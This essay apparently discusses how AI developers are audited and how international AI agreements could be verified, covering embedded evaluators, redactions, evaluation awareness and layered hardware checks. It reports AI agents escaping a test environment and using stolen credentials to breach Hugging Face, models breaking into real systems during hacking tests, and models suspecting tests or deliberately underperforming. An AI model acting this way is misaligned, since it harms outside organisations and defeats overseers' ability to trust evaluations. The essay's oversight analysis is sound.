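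New chips also take years to design and do nothing about the chips already in use. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every chip made from a certain date is governable. After two years, the older chips would still provide a quarter of the total, and after three years an eighth, if none of them wore out. A treaty that took effect during that time would have to cover the older chips by other means, such as network taps and inspections, or require their owners to switch them off.

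## Audit the developer and test the model independently

People have to test the model and examine its developer to find out what the model can do, how it tends to behave, whether its safeguards work, and whether the developer does what it promised. Even a complete record of what every chip did would not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon or whether the developer follows its own safety rules.

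In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models, so the result is a poor guide to how the public product behaves. But no hardware check could have revealed this behaviour, because a power sensor would have recorded ordinary inference in all 43 runs.

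Testing a model in this way is an *evaluation*. An audit also examines the company and compares the evidence with a claim or a standard. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had not intended to claim that it had audited anything, although people often cite it as an example of an AI auditor. METR's 2026 reviews are closer to audits because they assess a company's written claims about risk.

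### From scope to follow-up

An audit of a developer has roughly seven steps:

1. The parties agree on the scope, meaning which models, period and claims the auditor will examine.
2. The auditor lists the access it needs and records any refusals.
3. It repeats some of the company's tests and adds its own.
4. It interviews staff, ideally without their managers.
5. It writes up its findings and lets the company correct errors of fact.
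6. It publishes a report and discloses what the company removed.
7. It returns later to see whether the company has fixed the problems.

A narrow scope can make true findings misleading. An auditor that examines only released models might find no problems while the company runs a stronger, unreleased model on its own code.

The tests should include attacks on the safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks on the task. If one or two outsiders can find new weaknesses that quickly, the companies' own tests have probably missed others.

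Interviews help the auditor find out which documents to ask for. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and conversations with staff.

Auditors should report separately whether a company's claim is true and whether the company's evidence supports it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. One reason was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. But METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

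Even a request for records can uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident itself, so this looks like an honest mistake. But a dishonest company could have left out the same transcripts on purpose, so an auditor should choose the records itself rather than rely on the company's search.

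### What each kind of access can expose

The table lists six kinds of access, with a false claim that each could expose.

| What the auditor examines | A false claim it could expose | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the released model | "The model refuses to explain how to make this poison" | Abilities hidden by a filter; unreleased models |
| The model without filters, and its written reasoning | "The model lacks this ability" | Abilities that the questions fail to bring out |
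| The weights | "A little extra training could not add this ability" | How the developer produced the weights |
| Training records and earlier versions | "We never trained the model on the test questions" | Runs missing from the records |
| Records of use inside the company | "No model has acted without permission here" | Use that nobody logged |
| Staff, messages and documents | "The safety team approved this release" | Facts that staff hide or do not know |

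Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model may do its worst damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

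In an incident that became public in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to place its own staff inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this argument, but the timing of the problem supports it.

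Even auditors with access to everything in the table would depend on records the company wrote. They also need evidence that the model they tested is the one customers get, which proofs of inference could provide.

More access also makes the auditor a more valuable target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its devices in its offices, but it can then watch what they look at.

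### The four assurance levels

The table matches the four levels of assurance from Brundage and colleagues with the closest examples from 2026, though the matches are only rough.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it takes on trust | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system, typically for a few weeks | Most of what the company says | Outside tests before a release |
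| 2 | Works for months, repeats company tests and interviews staff | That nobody is actively deceiving it | METR's team inside Anthropic |
| 3 | Looks for concealment, with the help of monitoring equipment | That the equipment works as intended | None |
| 4, "treaty-grade" | Checks against a well-funded party that uses every opportunity to cheat | As little as possible | None |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Those levels are reasonable for companies that mostly make honest mistakes, but rival states need the fourth level.

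Suppose a company keeps two sets of training records and shows auditors the sanitized one. Auditors at the second level might repeat a few tests, get matching results and interview staff who believe the records are complete. To discover the fraud, they would need evidence the company could not alter afterwards, such as cryptographic commitments made during the run, copies of network traffic or a count of chip-hours. An audit meant to withstand deception therefore depends on the hardware checks, several of which are not ready.

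### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed this argument in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, so their conclusion will stop being reassuring as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing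 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but not check the facts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of their method. Letting such a critical review appear counts in Anthropic's favour, but under these terms the company could block a review and the public might never hear of it.

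METR had far more access for two reports in November on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have judged that without the company's internal data.

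The public could check much less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

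### Assessors inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов reports that the six evaluators received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

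OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their work, mainly as described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed; probably also the monitors themselves |
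| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside the model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-like access.

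In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Altman had not fulfilled his promise.

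The limits matter most for claims about the company itself. An assessor with model versions and test results can check whether a test works, but would struggle to find out whether managers ignored the result without reading internal messages or speaking freely with staff.

### Who pays, selects, redacts and publishes

An auditor that depends on fees from the company it examines has a reason to keep that company happy. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

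An auditor that refuses fees can still have other ties to developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant, and also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Disclosure can help readers allow for the social ties, but the second objection is harder to answer because a company could still end the arrangement.

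Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own assessors. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to exclude a possible spy, but it could also use this power against harsh critics. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors from an approved list and letting the company object only for stated reasons.

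Developers' rights to redact vary widely. Under the October terms, Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

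Anthropic gave up its veto over reports by the METR team in its offices. Transluce controls the text of its own report but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, including those results. The public would not know if an internal model behaved worse than the released ones.

Companies have accepted stronger terms before, at least for a pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without the power to block publication, though METR did not design the exercise to hold them firmly to account.

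### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had done.

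Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

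The public evidence does not show whether an employee disclosed too much to an auditor or the company used a confidentiality rule to punish an awkward witness. Either way, other employees have learned that contact with an evaluator can end in dismissal, and they cannot tell from OpenAI's statement what contact is allowed.

OpenAI's later terms with Apollo state the limit more clearly and tighten it. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms help keep rumours out of the report, but an employee who wanted to reveal misconduct in confidence would need another channel.

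An audit agreement could list what staff may tell the auditor, protect them from punishment for sharing it, and name an outside person to settle disputes. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people in the company, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients.

### When the model suspects a test

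Audits of behaviour assume that a model acts the same way in a test as it would elsewhere, but that assumption is weakening. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

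A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may behave normally even if it does. But the auditor can no longer assume that it would behave as well outside the test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If it behaved the same way everywhere, the auditor could be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar tasks was below about 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 960 of those cases, only 40 would show how it acts without that suspicion, and the auditor could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 7%. Even this may be too optimistic, because the 40 cases may be unusually simple, or the model may have suspected a test in some of them without mentioning it.

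Bad behaviour is informative even when a model suspects that it is being tested. But suspicion can also make a model look worse than it would elsewhere, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may take risks that it would otherwise avoid. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told that it was working in a simulation, but a mistake had connected it to the open internet.

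Models' awareness of being tested also makes it harder to measure progress. When the UK institute replayed the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognising the test, or both.

Auditors can publish with each result how often the model suspected a test, and check whether it behaved differently when it did. They can also examine records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to do this for OpenAI's internal use, and Goodfire's study of what happens inside the model may provide another kind of evidence. Even with these methods, 1,000 clean results cannot yet justify the confidence they once would have. A model can also deliberately perform badly on tests of what it can do, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

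### What the law requires

Most outside audits of AI developers are still voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but a pledge does not give anyone the right to enter. The table compares the main legal duties in four places.

| Place | Outside check | What the authorities can demand |
|---|---|---|
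| European Union | The law requires testing but not an outside tester; a voluntary code adds external evaluators, with exceptions | Documents and access to the model, including source code |
| California | None; large developers must describe their use of outside evaluators | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | None; large developers must publish their safety plans | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
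| China | The government reviews many public AI services before launch | Explanations of training data and algorithms, and help with inspections |

The EU has the strongest powers for examining a model's dangerous abilities. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

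California and New York rely on disclosure. A developer that never hires an auditor can comply with California's law as long as it discloses this. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state would have to discover that a statement was false before it could penalize the developer.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, the provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, mostly to check for forbidden or harmful content. Officials can also put their own questions to the model. Passing these outside checks shows little about whether a model can deceive its developer. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

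A foreign regulator's power comes mainly from its market, so a small country has less to bargain with. If a Californian company would rather leave Europe than hand over documents, the European Commission can keep the company's model out but may never see the evidence.

The developer's own government can also obstruct an audit. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An order like the one that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 could shut out a foreign auditor partway through.

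### Would another country accept the auditor?

A country would probably not accept an auditor from a rival country on reputation alone. METR's ties to American AI companies worry some Americans, and Chinese officials would have more reason to worry. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese institute that examined Chinese companies and answered to their government.

In financial auditing, such a dispute lasted more than a decade. American law requires a US oversight board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, but China did not give the board full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those firms' clients from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined. China gave access only when both sides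 had a lot to lose, and the results suggest that the Americans had been right not to rely on the auditors' reputation.

One advantage of AI audits is that another team can repeat some of the tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Any government can rerun a test on a model with published weights. For a secret model, a rival would want its own experts to help choose the questions and watch the test. It would also want to see the evidence behind the conclusions, the kind of material Anthropic mostly removed from METR's November assessment.

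## Combine the checks and decide what an alarm means

Recomputation misses work that the operator left out of the records, and a current sensor cannot show which model is running. A designer therefore has to combine checks so that one catches what another misses. The parties also have to agree on what to do when a check raises an alarm.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the possible checks into six *layers*. Each layer is a set of similar checks that together cover the accuracy of the prover's report, compliance with the rule, undeclared work on known chips, and hidden chips. In principle, any complete layer could verify an agreement on its own.

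| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Closest view of the computation | The verifier may distrust the maker, and fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Operators can add some versions to existing chips | Taps on the fastest links need redesigned hardware |
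| Sensors and recomputation | Trusted chips repeat samples, and power readings help account for the rest | Operators can add them to existing chips | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready to use | A violator may need only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with long precedent | Some people lie well |
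| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | May work without the prover's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers are less independent than the table suggests. Chips that block forbidden work would make a hidden data centre useless, but only after somebody had found the chip factories and the older chips without this feature. Baker and colleagues expect that search to rely on human sources and satellite images, so the chip layer would partly depend on other layers.

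Overlap between checks can also help, because evading one often exposes the violator to another. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, but few companies know how to do that, and one of their employees might reveal it. A person with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals. The chance that an insider reveals a violation may fall as AI takes over research. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and a largely automated laboratory could manage with far fewer, though it would still need people to build and repair its data centres.

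Harack and colleagues describe two ways to combine checks. In *compound verification*, one measure protects another. For example, inspectors could monitor a chip from the factory onwards so that nobody can break into its confidential computing features unnoticed. In *parallel verification*, separate checks look for the same violation. If a cheater has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance with another, the chance of getting past both is 1%, provided the checks fail independently.

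This multiplication applies only to checks that a cheater must pass on the same route. Five excellent checks on declared data centres won't detect work at a hidden one. A cheater could also do half the forbidden work on known chips and half on hidden ones, staying below the limit of detection in both places. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for instance by designing each check to detect violations half as large as those the agreement is meant to stop.

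### Match each threat to two checks

The table below matches the earlier threats with claims the parties might want to check. The two checks in each pair depend on different evidence, but one cause could still make both fail.

| Threat | Claim | One check | Another check | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm cutting costs | "We ran every promised safety test" | An auditor reruns a random sample of tests | The cloud company's records of chip-hours | The firm conceals a whole model |
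| A firm hiding a safety problem | "Training followed the agreed code and data" | The verifier repeats random parts of the run | Staff can report to an outside body | A few people slip harmful examples into the data before its approval |
| An operator serving a different model | "This is the model you tested" | The customer picks answers for the operator to prove | The chip attests to the software it loaded | Both checks use a commitment to the wrong weights |
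| A state misusing declared chips | "These chips do inference only" | Current sensors | Slow links between groups of chips | The operator secretly rewires the site |
| A state hiding chips | "No training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP" | Factory and sales records | Intelligence and whistleblowers | Smugglers supply many small sites with loyal staff |
| A verifier that spies | "The test reveals only a pass or a fail" | The prover reads the test program | The prover's guards measure how much data leaves | The verifier runs the test many times and learns a little from each result |
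| An insider | "Nobody copied the weights" | Two people must approve access | Taps record data leaving the building | Two colluding employees disguise the weights as ordinary traffic |

Hidden chips are the hardest case. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on chips already under control than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. It estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also have fewer employees and leave fewer public records, so satellites, document searches and whistleblowers all become less effective as sites get smaller. Tracking chips from the factory depends less on site size, so each of these methods is better combined with chip tracking than with another of the three.

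### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three checks look for the same violation and each misses it 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that one cause defeats all three checks 10% of the time, while each check still misses 30% of violations overall. In the other 90% of cases, each check misses a share *q*, where 0.1 + 0.9*q* = 0.3, so *q* is about 22%. If the checks fail independently in those cases, all three miss the violation 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11% of the time. That is about four times the 2.7% rate for fully independent checks, even though each check's own miss rate is the same.

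The next table compares ways to improve the scheme.

| Scheme | Violations that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Three checks with the shared cause | 11.0% |
| Add a fourth, equally good check that the same cause defeats | 10.2% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 70%, but for unrelated reasons | 7.7% |
| Halve the shared cause to 5%, with each check still missing 30% | 6.7% |

A poor whistleblower programme may therefore add more than another good sensor.

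The most serious shared cause is one operator controlling the whole site. The same people may supply the sensors' electricity, lay the cables past the taps, write the job records, decide which rooms inspectors see and tamper with the chips. Other shared causes are easier to overlook, such as two sensors using the same faulty recording of permitted work, or the verifier's chips coming from the same maker as the prover's.

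The parties can remove some of these causes by having different people supply and run the checks. Harack and colleagues suggest that the prover, the verifier and a third party could each provide a device that computes commitments to the same network traffic. If the results differed, all three parties would get an alert. A fake record would then have to get past three separately designed devices. The parties could also hire a team to defeat one check and see which others fail too. The 10% above is invented, and a designer can only guess at the real figure without such tests.

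Combining checks can also raise the false alarm rate. If each of the three has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 14%. Requiring two checks to agree would cut this to 0.7%, but it would raise the chance of missing a violation from 2.7% to 22%, even if the checks miss violations independently. A sensible compromise is to let any one alarm start a simple follow-up and require more evidence for an accusation.

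### Detect the violation in time

A violator can copy the weights as soon as training ends, so a later discovery may lead to punishment but cannot undo the result. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. Suppose inspectors need five days to get inside, about the longest wait under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the parties need seven more to judge the evidence and one to cut the power. To stop the run before it finishes, they need an alarm by day 16.

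| Source of the alarm | Day of the alarm | Day the power goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensors, with a day's evidence combined | 1 | 14, with the run about half finished |
| Check of job logs every two weeks | Up to 14 | Up to 27, just before the end |
| Three-week audit every three months | 21 to 111 | 34 to 124, after the end |
| Intelligence finding | Weeks to years, if ever | Probably after the end |

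The fastest check works only at sites the verifier knows about. If a state trained the same model on 30,000 hidden chips, the run would take 96 days and no sensor would monitor it. Intelligence or a whistleblower would have to reveal it by day 83.

Baker and colleagues estimate that checking several times as often costs roughly that many times as much, and they note that saving a few hours this way helps little if governments then deliberate for days. In the example, cutting deliberation from seven days to two would save five days without any new equipment.

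Provers may want slower checks. An army might commit to its records at once but reveal them only a year later, when they are less useful to an enemy. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with long delays and shortening them gradually. But a violator could use a forbidden model for 11 months before such a check exposed it.

If better algorithms cut the run to 3.6 days, as in the earlier example, the 13-day procedure would finish too late. The verifier would need the right to pause the chips before anyone had proved a violation, or a way to block the run in advance. Requiring a licence for each job or keeping the links between a site's chips slow does not depend on a quick response.

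The time a country has to respond to cheating also depends on whether it is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, the United States would have about six months to discover Chinese cheating and resume its own work before it lost its lead. China would have no lead to protect it if the United States cheated, so it might reasonably demand faster checks.

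### From alarm to finding

Even a good check can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are cheating, and a check catches 90% of the cheating sites but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags nine cheating sites and about 50 honest ones, so a flagged site has only a 15% chance of being a cheat. If an independent check with the same error rates also flags the site, the chance rises to 77%, and if a third such check flags it, to 98%.

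The parties should therefore agree in advance on how to move from an alarm to a response:

1. **Repeat the check.** The verifier reruns the declared job, preferably with another sensor and a new reference recording.
2. **Ask for an explanation.** The prover gets a short deadline, perhaps a day. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of experts for such questions, so that a request for information does not have to begin as a public accusation.
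3. **Inspect.** The verifier samples more jobs at the suspicious site, recounts the chips and interviews staff. If doubts remain, tests could reveal more than a pass or a fail. The prover's own employees could examine the code next, and as a last resort the verifier could read it.
4. **Judge.** The responsible body finds a violation, finds none or declares the case unresolved. It also has to decide whether the culprit is the cloud company, its customer or the government.
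5. **Respond.** The other parties could withdraw shared benefits, restrict exports, impose sanctions or stop complying themselves.

The first four steps draw on options that Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous findings. Their list also includes an emergency pause of some or all of the prover's chips during an investigation. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips for five days would cost $24 million. The parties could limit the pause to the suspicious part of the site and have the verifier pay if the alarm turns out to be false.

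Baker and colleagues suggest identifying the culprit by requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could be expected to notice. A government that reports a company's secret training run probably did not order it. If it failed to report the run, that would count against it, though the failure might only show that its monitoring was poor.

Agreeing on a judge is harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the agency works with the consent of states and cannot enforce its findings alone. It says any AI equivalent would probably have the same limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports independent American and Chinese verification, so each country could reach its own conclusion. That avoids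 a deadlock over the facts but may leave two opposing verdicts. A neutral body might be more credible to other countries, but Baker and colleagues point out that it would lack the major powers' intelligence services and might take longer to set up.

### Provers that blur the evidence and verifiers that want a pretext

A false accusation can convince an honest prover that compliance is pointless. The agreement can reduce this risk by setting the standard of proof before there is a suspect. The prover also needs its own copy of the sensor data to challenge the analysis. If the case ends without a finding, the verifier should record that outcome and not count the alarm as evidence in the next dispute.

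A dishonest prover may create ambiguity on purpose. It could run strange but legal jobs until inspectors get used to alarms, then hide a forbidden job among the legal ones. It could also flood the verifier with complicated declarations. Harack and colleagues suggest limiting the number and complexity of declarations. They also cite the START treaty on nuclear weapons, which required each party to broadcast data from its missile tests so that the other could receive it. An AI agreement could likewise forbid conduct that makes checking harder, even if it is otherwise harmless.

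The verifier can also count unresolved alarms. If honest sites average two a year and the alarms occur independently, only about one honest site in 220 would have seven or more in a given year by chance. Among 1,000 honest sites, four or five would still reach seven each year, so a high count should lead to closer inspection, not an automatic penalty. Baker and colleagues consider partial penalties for ambiguous cases, which would deter a prover from building one large violation out of many doubtful ones but would also punish some innocent provers.

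The verifier may have bad motives as well. In 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. A hostile verifier could demand inspections to map a rival's data centres, or keep demanding them until a refusal gave it an excuse to leave the agreement. The parties could limit the number of urgent inspections each year, include experts from other countries and require more than one party to approve any shutdown.

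No procedure can restrain a government that has already decided to act. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the nuclear inspectors, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later, but the inspectors' report gave other governments evidence with which to judge the American case.

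### What is ready, and what inspectors can replace

The main studies seem to disagree about how soon an AI agreement could be verified.

| Study | Usable at the time of writing | Still needs work | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Counting chips, installing cameras and keeping registers | Most other methods; secure location features in chips would take at least two years | Governments strongly want an agreement, but cheats may spend billions |
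| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Checks on pooled resources, and on shared knowledge or chips if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Rules on computing: about one year for a few key data centres, one to three years for wider coverage | Training works well across small sites, and armies use AI for secret work |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All three technical layers, with no date given | A violation needs thousands of chips for months, and a determined state may try to hide it |
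| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A halt to large training runs, with inspectors constantly near the chips | Chip features that would allow more uses with fewer inspections | The United States and China lead the agreement and accept the inspectors |

Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from designing checks for different kinds of agreement. Harack and colleagues want to check detailed rules, even on secret military computing, without revealing the data. Baker and colleagues also want to protect secrets but leave out small-scale computing, which makes their problem easier. Scher and colleagues would stop all large training runs, so inspectors would not have to judge whether one was safe.

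The studies also count different parts of the work. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring may need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. A few months may be enough to equip a handful of sites but not a whole country.

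Agreement among these four studies is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be, because some of the same people worked on them. Miles Brundage helped write both the Harack and Baker reports, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Harack report and both reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Both of the institute's reports rely on physical access where technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace those methods. A year later, Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the parties would move chips into monitored buildings and switch off any whose use they could not verify. They judged the treaty technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

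Site access works best for checking simple physical claims. Inspectors can count chips, confirm that a fast cable is missing or watch a rack that has no power. They cannot see which model a running chip is using unless the prover shows them its secret code and data. Access also does not help with a building that nobody has found.

Governments can make access less intrusive by keeping AI data centres separate from weapons plants, as Harack and colleagues advise. They observe that an inspector walking through a data centre learns little of value, unlike one walking through a weapons plant. Two governments that needed an agreement within months could then count the known chips, station inspectors beside them and switch off any they could not check. To permit training up to a limit, they would also need a reliable way to repeat parts of secret training runs, which is not ready yet.

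## Get rival governments to accept and test the checks

Even a sensor that works perfectly can be useless if one side distrusts it. Suppose American engineers build a network tap for a Chinese data centre, meant to report only hashes of the traffic. The Chinese operator may suspect that it also sends readable data to Washington. If Chinese engineers build it instead, the Americans may suspect that it ignores one of the cables. Either government could then dismiss an alarm as a trick, and a clean result would not reassure them.

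### The nuclear tests of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with underground nuclear tests. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited each test to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT, but the US Senate had not approved it. American experts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the earthquake-like waves they produced. These waves pass more easily through the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the ground in Nevada, so a formula fitted to Nevada overestimated the Soviet tests. In a typical formula, a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude. If the rock added another 0.3, a 100-kiloton test would look like a 250-kiloton one. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the rock explained the high estimates.

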